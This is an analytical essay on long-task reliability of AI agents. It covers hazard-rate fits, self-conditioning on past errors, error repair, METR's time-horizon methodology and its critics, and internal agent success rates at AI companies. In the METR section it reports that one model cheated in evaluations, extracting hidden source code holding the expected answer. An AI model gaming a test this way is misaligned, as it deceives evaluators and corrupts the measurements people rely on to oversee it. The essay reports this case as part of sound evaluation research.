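Gus Hamilton fitted this curve to METR's data in January 2026. The values of k were significantly below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate.

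A lower k makes high reliability much harder to reach. With k at 0.6, the 99% horizon is 1/1,160 of the 50% horizon instead of 1/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours would have a 99% horizon of only 31 seconds, and going from 50% to 99% on the same task would take about three years instead of 22 months. Error rates on short tasks would still fall steadily, but they would halve every 6 months instead of every 3.6.

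METR's logistic curve fitted the data only slightly better than the Weibull in Hamilton's analysis. In March 2026, METR left out one group of similar tasks at a time and tested how well each type of curve predicted the results on the omitted group. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic curve did about equally well. But their estimates differ greatly at high success rates. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's, and concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

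A fitted k can be below 1 even if the hazard doesn't fall during any task. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. It completes 72% of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, that rate would imply 4% success on ten-hour tasks. The actual rate is 25%, because the agent still completes half of the easier tasks. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that no logistic or Weibull curve of success against task length can rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

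Repeated runs help because they show how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Zhao used METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five strongest models in the older of two data releases, the hazard seemed to rise. These estimates assume, among other things, that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a separate one-hour task.

Zhao tested that assumption on two small open models, using a chain of simple calculations in which each step needs the previous result. In one experiment, 87% of runs got the first 24 steps right when the task ended there, but 72% did when the same task continued to step 48. The second model's success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it ended at 48. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in the first model and about half in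 the second. When Zhao gave the first model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value, its error rate fell back to that of a short task.

So e is not constant, at least for these models. Steps they can do in a short task become harder in a longer one. Neither model worked as an agent with tools, so the size of the effect may differ for such agents, but the result undermines any attempt to infer how the hazard changes during a task from success rates at different task lengths.

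### Small gains per step and long tasks

If errors are independent and permanent, the number of steps H that a model completes with probability s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where p is its accuracy per step. Raising p from 99% to 99.5% doubles the 50% horizon from 69 to 138 steps, and raising it to 99.9% extends it to 693. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to argue that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress look slow. A gain of half a point looks trivial, but it can double the length of task a model completes.

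Sinha and colleagues then measured how long models can carry out a plan that is given to them. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. Almost all the models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But without written reasoning, even the best of the small open models, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. If its error rate were constant, it would have to be at least 4.5% per turn.

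Models that reason before answering did far better. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions each model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula above, GPT-5's accuracy per step was about 99.99% and Gemini's 99.81%. A test of single steps would barely separate the two, although GPT-5 completed tasks 18 times as long as Gemini's. These models are more than a year old, and adding numbers is much simpler than most real work, so the comparison between models is more useful than the step counts.

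### Models that copy their own errors

Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models remained almost perfectly accurate. They made more new errors as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a history full of errors is another error.

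*Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar pattern on multiple-choice science questions. Seven open models tended to repeat wrong answers already in the conversation, and the tendency grew with the number of earlier mistakes. Seeing earlier answers also made the models more confident, even when those answers were wrong.

Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning, but training models to reason before they answer seems to have eliminated it on this task. The accuracy of Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning trained these models to complete the task rather than produce a likely continuation, or that removing old reasoning from the conversation helped. Using other people's annotations of published records of failed agent runs, they also made a rough estimate that between 20%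 and 48% of the failed runs, depending on the benchmark, showed something similar to self-conditioning.

Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely, matters in tasks where errors can be repaired, because it adds new errors while the agent still has old ones to fix. The best reply to LeCun's argument about compounding errors is that models can correct themselves, and self-conditioning weakens that reply. It can't affect a task that the first error ruins, because the task has already failed before the model can copy the error.

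### How often agents repair their errors

Whether repair is possible depends partly on the task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyzed 10,664 runs and found that success fell roughly geometrically with task length, as the simple formula predicts. Among three types of step-by-step task, success fell fastest in the one where a single wrong edit spoils every later step. The type of task mattered almost as much as the model.

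*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures on how often agents repair their own errors. It covers 1,403 errors from 1,259 agent runs. AI models proposed the error labels, and three researchers checked each one. Agents repaired 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks without outside help, usually within two or three steps.

On the desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 1.9 errors per run and repaired 45.6% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released seven months later, made 1.0 and repaired 65.9%. Unrepaired errors per run therefore fell by two thirds, from 1.05 to 0.35. Making fewer errors contributed somewhat more to this drop than repairing a larger share of them. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but one would not expect this improvement in repair if it had reached a plateau.

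Small models are much worse at recovering from their own mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, which has eight billion parameters, recovered from only 19% of its wrong steps on two tool-use benchmarks.

Repairing only some errors is of little use. In the data from Duan and colleagues, agents completed 60% of tasks when they repaired every error, 18% when they repaired only some and 21% when they repaired none. The simple formula assumes that one unrepaired error makes a task fail, and in these data it usually does. Some of the advantage of full repair may arise because errors are easier to repair in easier tasks.

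Agents that fail have often had the information they needed. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The error typically occurred in the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the end, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out successful repairs, and an AI model annotated the runs. Still, the results suggest that many errors become permanent only because agents ignore the evidence against them.

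Sinha and colleagues got higher accuracy by dropping old turns, which suggests that deleting mistakes from an agent's history could help prevent self-conditioning. In their task, however, an old mistake did not make later additions any harder. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had entered a wrong value in a plan. They restored 319 such situations, changed only the record of past actions and let another model continue.

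The model got 66% of the next few entries right when a truthful note named the error and gave the right value, compared with 51% when the note was empty. Pakhomov and colleagues also rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the plan, and this lowered the share from 50% to 44%. Agents therefore need an accurate record of any mistake whose effects remain.

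### What a plateau per step would mean for long tasks

If the rate of unrepaired errors per step stops falling at some value f, the 50% horizon can't grow beyond about 0.69/f steps. An f of 0.01% would limit the 50% horizon to about 6,900 steps and the 99% horizon to about 100. Such a plateau would stop the growth of time horizons at every success rate. Horizons that keep doubling are therefore evidence against a plateau in the error rate, unless agents are doing the same work in fewer steps.

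Even if agents kept making errors just as often, they could complete longer tasks by repairing more of those errors. An agent that makes errors on 1% of its steps could complete tasks five times as long, with the same chance of success, if it repaired 90% of them instead of 50%. Developers can also split a long task into short ones and check each result, as long as a person or a program can tell whether it is correct.

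Growing 50% horizons don't rule out a floor on the error rate for short tasks, though. METR notes that models occasionally fail even very easy tasks. Suppose 2% of a model's attempts fail for reasons unrelated to task length, such as a misread instruction. Its 50% horizon would be only 3% shorter than without these failures and could keep doubling for years, but the model could not reach 99% reliability even on the shortest tasks. Detecting such a floor takes hundreds of trials on short tasks.

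## Time horizons: the length of task a model can complete

Most of the evidence that time horizons keep doubling comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Forecasters, journalists and politicians cite its chart of time horizons against release dates. The chart mainly tracks capability, since it plots the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. But METR fits a whole curve of success rates for each model, and that curve is also relevant to reliability.

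### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, which take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

METR measures the length of a task by paying skilled professionals to complete it as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts their average experience at about five years. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which one very slow person affects less than an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's public data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They note that people typically made about four attempts at a task, and that METR used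 an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable timings.

Each model then attempts every task several times as an agent, usually six or eight. METR checks suspicious runs for cheating and fits a logistic curve to the model's passes and failures. For a task of length t, the curve gives

odds of success = (h / t)^b

METR fits h and b separately for each model. When t equals h, the odds of success are even, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If b is 1, doubling the length of a task halves the odds, and if b is 0.6, it cuts them by about a third. Because some tasks are very similar, METR groups tasks into families and gives each task in a large family less weight.

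The horizon at any success rate p follows from setting the odds to p/(1 − p) and solving for t:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

The horizon at 80% success is h × (1/4)^(1/b). METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. To get confidence intervals for a horizon, METR repeats the fit many times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and attempts.

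A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success varies from task to task. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that included GPT-5's horizon at the time, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Across 26 models, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Most failures near the horizon are therefore systematic, like those of the best agents in the Princeton study.

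The formula also connects horizons to error rates. If b stays the same, each doubling of h multiplies the odds of success on every task by 2^b. A straight line on METR's chart then implies that log-odds also rise in a straight line, which on easy tasks amounts to steady improvement. But the curve assumes that there is no error floor, so its predicted success rate approaches 100% as tasks get shorter, even if the models' actual success rate does not.

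### How fast horizons have grown

METR found in its original March 2025 paper that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ten months later, METR revised its task suite, raising the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the doubling times from the two versions.

| Models released | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
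|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the original estimates for the oldest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth was faster in recent years on both sets of tasks, but switching to the new set also shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. The switch lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A doubling time of "about four months" therefore depends on the set of tasks and the starting date.

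The estimates for individual models have wide error bars. In the next table, the first five rows come from the January revision, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by METR researcher Cotra (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
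| o3 | Apr 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure that had made the horizons of recent models up to about 20% too long. Only the last row includes the correction.

The intervals widen toward the end because the suite had few tasks left that the best models fail. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) reported a different problem a month later. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected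 and counted such attempts.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on an updated suite that includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that most of the human times in the updated suite are estimates.

The working-week figure can't be added to the earlier table, because the article gives no success rate for tasks of that length. The tasks also changed, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was so imprecise that comparing it with a later figure can't show whether growth sped up or slowed.

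### What the curve implies above 80%

METR publishes horizons for success rates of 50% and 80%. Many people who delegate work need success rates far above 80%, and the formula gives a horizon for any rate. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes b about 0.6. The next table extends that curve and compares it with the half-life model, which assumes a constant hazard and the same 50% horizon.

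| Success rate | Horizon, logistic curve | Horizon, constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 70 minutes | 3.9 hours |
| 90% | 18 minutes | 1.8 hours |
| 99% | 19 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.4 seconds | 1 minute |

The two models' 99% horizons differ by a factor of more than 30. The logistic figure is also very sensitive to the 80% horizon. If the 80% horizon had been one hour instead of 70 minutes, the 99% horizon would be about 11 seconds. An estimate of 0.4 seconds is meaningless in practice because it is shorter than any task in the suite.

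A few failures on very easy tasks can flatten the entire logistic curve, as Alexander Barry of METR explained in a sensitivity study in March 2026. The curve predicts almost certain success on the shortest tasks. If it predicts 99.9% and the model succeeds only 90% of the time, the fit incurs a heavy penalty, which only a flatter curve can reduce. Flattening the curve lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

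A model can get a longer 50% horizon by failing more often on easy tasks, which is an awkward property in a measure that people use to judge progress. Barry showed this by treating Opus 4.6 as if it had succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

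One of Barry's remedies was to multiply the predicted success rate by 0.995. With this reliability ceiling, the predicted failure rate never falls below 0.5%, however short the task is. Barry borrowed the number from research on how often people fail at trivial tasks and did not choose it with much care. On tasks left out of the fit, the curve predicted results about as well with the ceiling as without it.

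METR's data can't show whether models have an error floor of 0.5%, which would make 99.9% reliability impossible even on the shortest tasks.

METR says it would need many more very short tasks to measure a 99% horizon, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, estimated in a January 2026 note for METR that the measurement would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than the entire suite contains. By the rule of three, 300 successes without a failure are just enough to bound the error rate below 1%. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were broken, scores could not exceed 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

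METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown in much the same way. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Kwa points out, the two horizons are not fully independent. Both come from a curve with only two parameters, which can't fit high and low success rates separately. Better results on hard tasks can even lower a model's 80% horizon. If all models' curves have the same slope, as in the version that did best in Barry's test on omitted tasks, the 80% horizon is a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two have to grow at the same rate whatever happens to rare failures.

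### Uncertain horizons, steadier doubling times

Barry also replaced the logistic curve with other curves, including the Weibull and several that assume no particular shape. For Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factof about 1.5 across the reasonable choices, and the 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most of these choices lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon. Other models' horizons changed less because they were further from the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

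The selection of tasks in the suite matters more. Fewer than 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, and Barry calls this the main source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction. About 15% of the tasks are public. Without them, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from almost 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of research-engineering problems, and Opus 4.6 always solved one that Opus 4.5 had never solved. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them, so the gain may be real.

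Human times are noisy too. Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The largest of many noisy values are likely to be too large, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than METR assumes. Correcting for this might lower the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but Barry couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction. Capping task lengths at eight hours lowered the horizons of recent models by only 10% to 15%.

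The growth rate is much less sensitive to these problems than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

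METR leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes, even though someone who gives up after five hours would have needed more than five hours to finish. Including these attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa defends leaving them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task.

Doubling times depend only on the ratios between horizons, so they don't change if every task length is wrong by the same factor. If every task really takes twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles, and the line on the logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the percentage error grows or shrinks with task length.

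Such an error is most likely in the long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite, and used estimates for the rest. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from 1 hour to 12 in about a year, doubling every 3.3 months. If METR had overestimated the long tasks by a factor of two but got the short ones right, the horizon would really have grown from 1 hour to 6, doubling every 4.6 months, which is slower but still far from a plateau.

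The error could also go the other way. ErnestScribbler suspects that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, who would have finished them faster. Long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than METR's chart shows. METR has not published the data needed to check this.

Equal steps on the chart may also not represent equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty vary freely with task length instead of assuming that it rises in a straight line with the logarithm of length. They found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for models. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's did,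 mainly for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

The flat stretch affects the years around GPT-4, when a modest gain in ability could produce a large jump in the horizon. It doesn't undermine the estimates from late 2025, because the different curves nearly coincide for the strongest models. However, Nguyen and Fithian warn that a similar stretch could appear among tasks longer than about 30 hours, the limit of the data they used. Horizons would then rise sharply while ability hardly changed. An unusually steep stretch would instead make horizons look like they had reached a plateau even as ability kept improving.

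### Whether the method builds in the trend

*How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the LessWrong user shash42, makes the more radical objection that the regular doubling comes "almost tautologically" from METR's method. It argues that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task is almost certain to continue the straight line on the logarithmic chart. It adds that METR tends to include only models it expects to set a record, and that developers are trying to improve on tasks of this kind.

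The objection is right about how scores convert to horizons. Suppose the task lengths in a suite were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 minute to 17 hours, a span of ten doublings. A model that solved another tenth of the tasks would roughly double its horizon. Exponential growth in the horizon would mean only that the share of solved tasks rises by the same number of percentage points in each period.

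But although the logistic curve determines how many hours a gain in the share adds to the horizon, nothing in the method makes the share rise at a constant speed. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates when it fits a model's horizon, and they accept the exponential growth as an empirical finding. If next year's models solved no more tasks than this year's, their horizons would be no longer. If each additional tenth of the tasks took twice as long to gain as the one before, the line would bend.

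Selecting models that seem likely to set a record is reasonable for a chart of the best available systems, but it could delay recognition of a plateau. If new models stopped improving and METR chose not to test them, the chart would show a gap instead of a flat line. METR also says that it has limited capacity and that people shouldn't treat its reporting as a complete record of the most capable models.

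METR defends the exponential trend on the grounds that, for models up to March 2025, it fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date). METR rejects an S-curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing down. The early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would lead to very different predictions of where the curve levels off. That is a good reason to distrust a forecast plateau, but it isn't evidence that growth won't level off. Jonas Moss, in a Bayesian reanalysis, also disputes that METR's data can distinguish between the possible trends.

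### Clean tests and messy work

The most common criticism is that METR's tasks are unlike real jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce.

METR agrees with much of this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. The human times come from people who don't know the project, so METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often be faster. In METR's own studies, models did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when they were graded on the overall quality of the work rather than only by an automatic test. METR says even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs.

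Kwa adds that this is hard to fix because any task a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, and developers train on such tasks extensively. To avoid overestimating what models do in real work, METR would have to build tasks more realistic than those the AI companies have.

Horizons also differ greatly between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of task, using existing results and adjusting for questions that people often get wrong. According to Kwa's summary, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. METR found similar exponential growth in the other fields, which is its best answer to the objection that the trend holds only for tidy programming problems. The growth rate measured in one field may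 therefore apply to another, even though the horizon itself does not.

A time horizon makes little sense for some kinds of work because task length hardly predicts success. METR found only a weak relationship between length and success on questions about videos. OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and how often a model succeeded on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, even though price should roughly reflect the hours a job takes. Kwa still doesn't know why. When length and success are unrelated, the fitted curve is nearly flat and could cross 50% at almost any length.

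The November 2026 report partly addressed the criticism by adding tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, who co-led the Princeton study of agent reliability, welcomed the new tasks and said the poor results on open-ended work did not surprise him.

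One likely cause is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. It is much harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. If so, error rates could keep falling steadily on work that a program can check and much more slowly on other work. Naam argues from company data that such a gap already exists and is growing.

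Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the results on judgment are not evidence of a plateau. METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, but a year later Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar", according to Faisal. METR has too few of these tasks to fit a doubling time, and ratings from two dates can't show whether the improvement is steady or about to stall.

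## Failure rates in real work

The real research that agents now do inside AI companies is a larger source of evidence than METR's few judgment-heavy tasks. Agents may fail at this work more often than on benchmarks, and their error rate may fall at a different pace. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published figures on this work in 2026.

### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) covers tasks that the company's research staff gave to coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes and sorted the rest by the estimated time a person would have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. But a person had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

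A second report, in November, gave success rates without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists them for two groups of tasks. The last two columns are calculated from those rates.

| Estimated human time | Success, March 2026 | Success, October 2026 | Errors halve every | Odds of success double every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 14 months | 4.6 months |
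| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 17 months | 3.8 months |

On Humanity's Last Exam, errors halved every 12 months and the odds of success doubled every 4.4 months. By this measure, progress on OpenAI's own work was about as fast as on this hard benchmark. Agents working alone still failed more than half of the tasks in both groups.

Success also varied widely by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

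The way OpenAI judged success makes all these rates uncertain. A classifier that wrongly marks some good results as failures creates an error floor, as a faulty answer key does. Leaving out unclear outcomes can bias the rate in either direction. If a third of all tasks had unclear outcomes and agents succeeded on 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 31% to 64%. Small samples also add noise. OpenAI dropped points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from the September charts, but a success rate of 46% measured on 50 sessions still has a standard error of 7 points. OpenAI also changed its method for the November comparison, so the two reports can't be combined into one series.

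### How delegation can hide or mimic a trend

Researchers choose which tasks to give agents, and their choices change as they learn what agents can do. OpenAI cautioned that, for this reason, its figures do not isolate changes in capability.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of coding tasks, and that these rates never change. If monitoring makes up a tenth of its work, its overall success rate is 30%. If researchers notice that it is good at monitoring and raise monitoring to half of its work, the overall rate rises to 52%. This 22-point gain comes entirely from the change in the mix of tasks, yet it is almost as large as the gain OpenAI reported for tasks of two to four hours.

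The agent's overall success rate can also fall while it gets better at every kind of work. Suppose it improves to 89% on monitoring and 40% on coding, while monitoring shrinks from half of its work to a tenth. Its overall success rate falls from 52% to 45%, and someone who saw only that rate might think that progress had stopped.

Among OpenAI's researchers, monitoring was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August, which would tend to raise the average. The researchers also delegated more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower it, although sorting tasks by length removes part of that effect. These changes were fast. *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, measures use by its value at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At roughly one doubling a month, most of the tasks in October would be ones that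 researchers had not been delegating in March.

Events inside the company can also shift the mix. EconoTimes reports that safety and alignment work at OpenAI rose 77% from January through September. OpenAI linked the increase to new hires, staff who moved into safety work and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

The number of interventions also depends on how closely people watch. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of the researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Someone running four agents will probably step in less often than someone running one. Some tasks that used to count as assisted would then count as unassisted successes, even if the agents had not changed.

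Changes in what people delegate probably don't explain the whole rise, because success increased steeply in both length groups while the same company's models were improving on benchmarks. But the published averages don't show how much these changes contributed.

A success rate for delegated tasks also leaves out the work people keep. Arvind Narayanan, who worked on the Princeton study of agent reliability, expects people to hand over anything they can specify as a task and keep the work in between, which is essential but hard to formalize. Agents could then succeed at nearly everything people gave them while research still depended on people.

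### What Google DeepMind reported

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. According to the news outlet Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

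The remaining 12% is not a success rate, since a person may steer a change that would have worked anyway, or write part of it because that is quicker than explaining it. It is also not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because Google's figure covers code changes and OpenAI's covers delegated tasks of a certain length. A figure for only one date also can't show whether the need for human help is shrinking.

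Google DeepMind reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment. A steady rise is evidence against a general plateau in capability. If the index works like Epoch AI's, where equal steps mean equal gains in log-odds on a given task, the rise also implies that error rates on the underlying tests were falling steadily. The trend does not show that agents failed less often in the company's daily work.

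### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In November, the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam used the data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of task that agents inside each company can complete with 80% success. The lengths predicted from benchmarks for the same models were 33 times as long as his estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as his estimate for Google. Naam had already argued against an imminent explosion of self-improving AI in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026).

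Naam estimated a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models from any company on September 1. He put this at 133 times OpenAI's real horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies real horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

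OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The next table shows METR's logistic formula fitted to the two length groups, with each group placed at the logarithmic midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The last row assumes that a fifth of all delegated tasks were impossible and gives the horizon for the remaining tasks.

| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
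|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 80% horizon, if a fifth of tasks were impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

The 80% horizon of 16 minutes in October is extrapolated far beyond the data, because neither length group contains tasks shorter than two hours. It is close to Naam's 12 minutes, and its slow growth also fits his claim. But if agents had succeeded on 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes. A slightly worse result would have made the horizon much longer, which is the same odd behavior that Barry found in METR's own curve.

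At 50% success, which requires less extrapolation, the horizon doubled about every five months. METR's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, so the gap may have been widening at that level too, but much more slowly.

### Three objections to the comparison

Naam lists three objections from readers. One is that he used the wrong index. His benchmark horizons are conversions from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), not METR measurements. The ECI puts many benchmarks and models on a single scale.

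The conversion seems to exaggerate the figure for the best models. Kinniment and colleagues found that public models had 50% horizons of up to 27 hours in November, almost the same as the 26.7 hours that Naam compares with 80% horizons inside the companies. For models METR has measured, the 80% horizon was roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 27 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about 3 to 7 hours. That is 14 to 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, not 133 times. The ratio of 33 for OpenAI's own models is more plausible because it is within this range, though at the high end.

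Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, in which case data from OpenAI and Google would understate what the best agents do in real work. Such a lead can't explain the ratios of 33 and 41, because they compare each company's internal results with benchmark estimates for its own models. It could affect the larger ratios, which use the best models from any company.

Benchmarks show no large lead either. According to *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI in November. Anthropic had recently been improving faster, according to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong. OpenAI's pace on the index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both jumps came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later.

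Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. It shows a rapid change in who does the work, but there is no success rate for that work.

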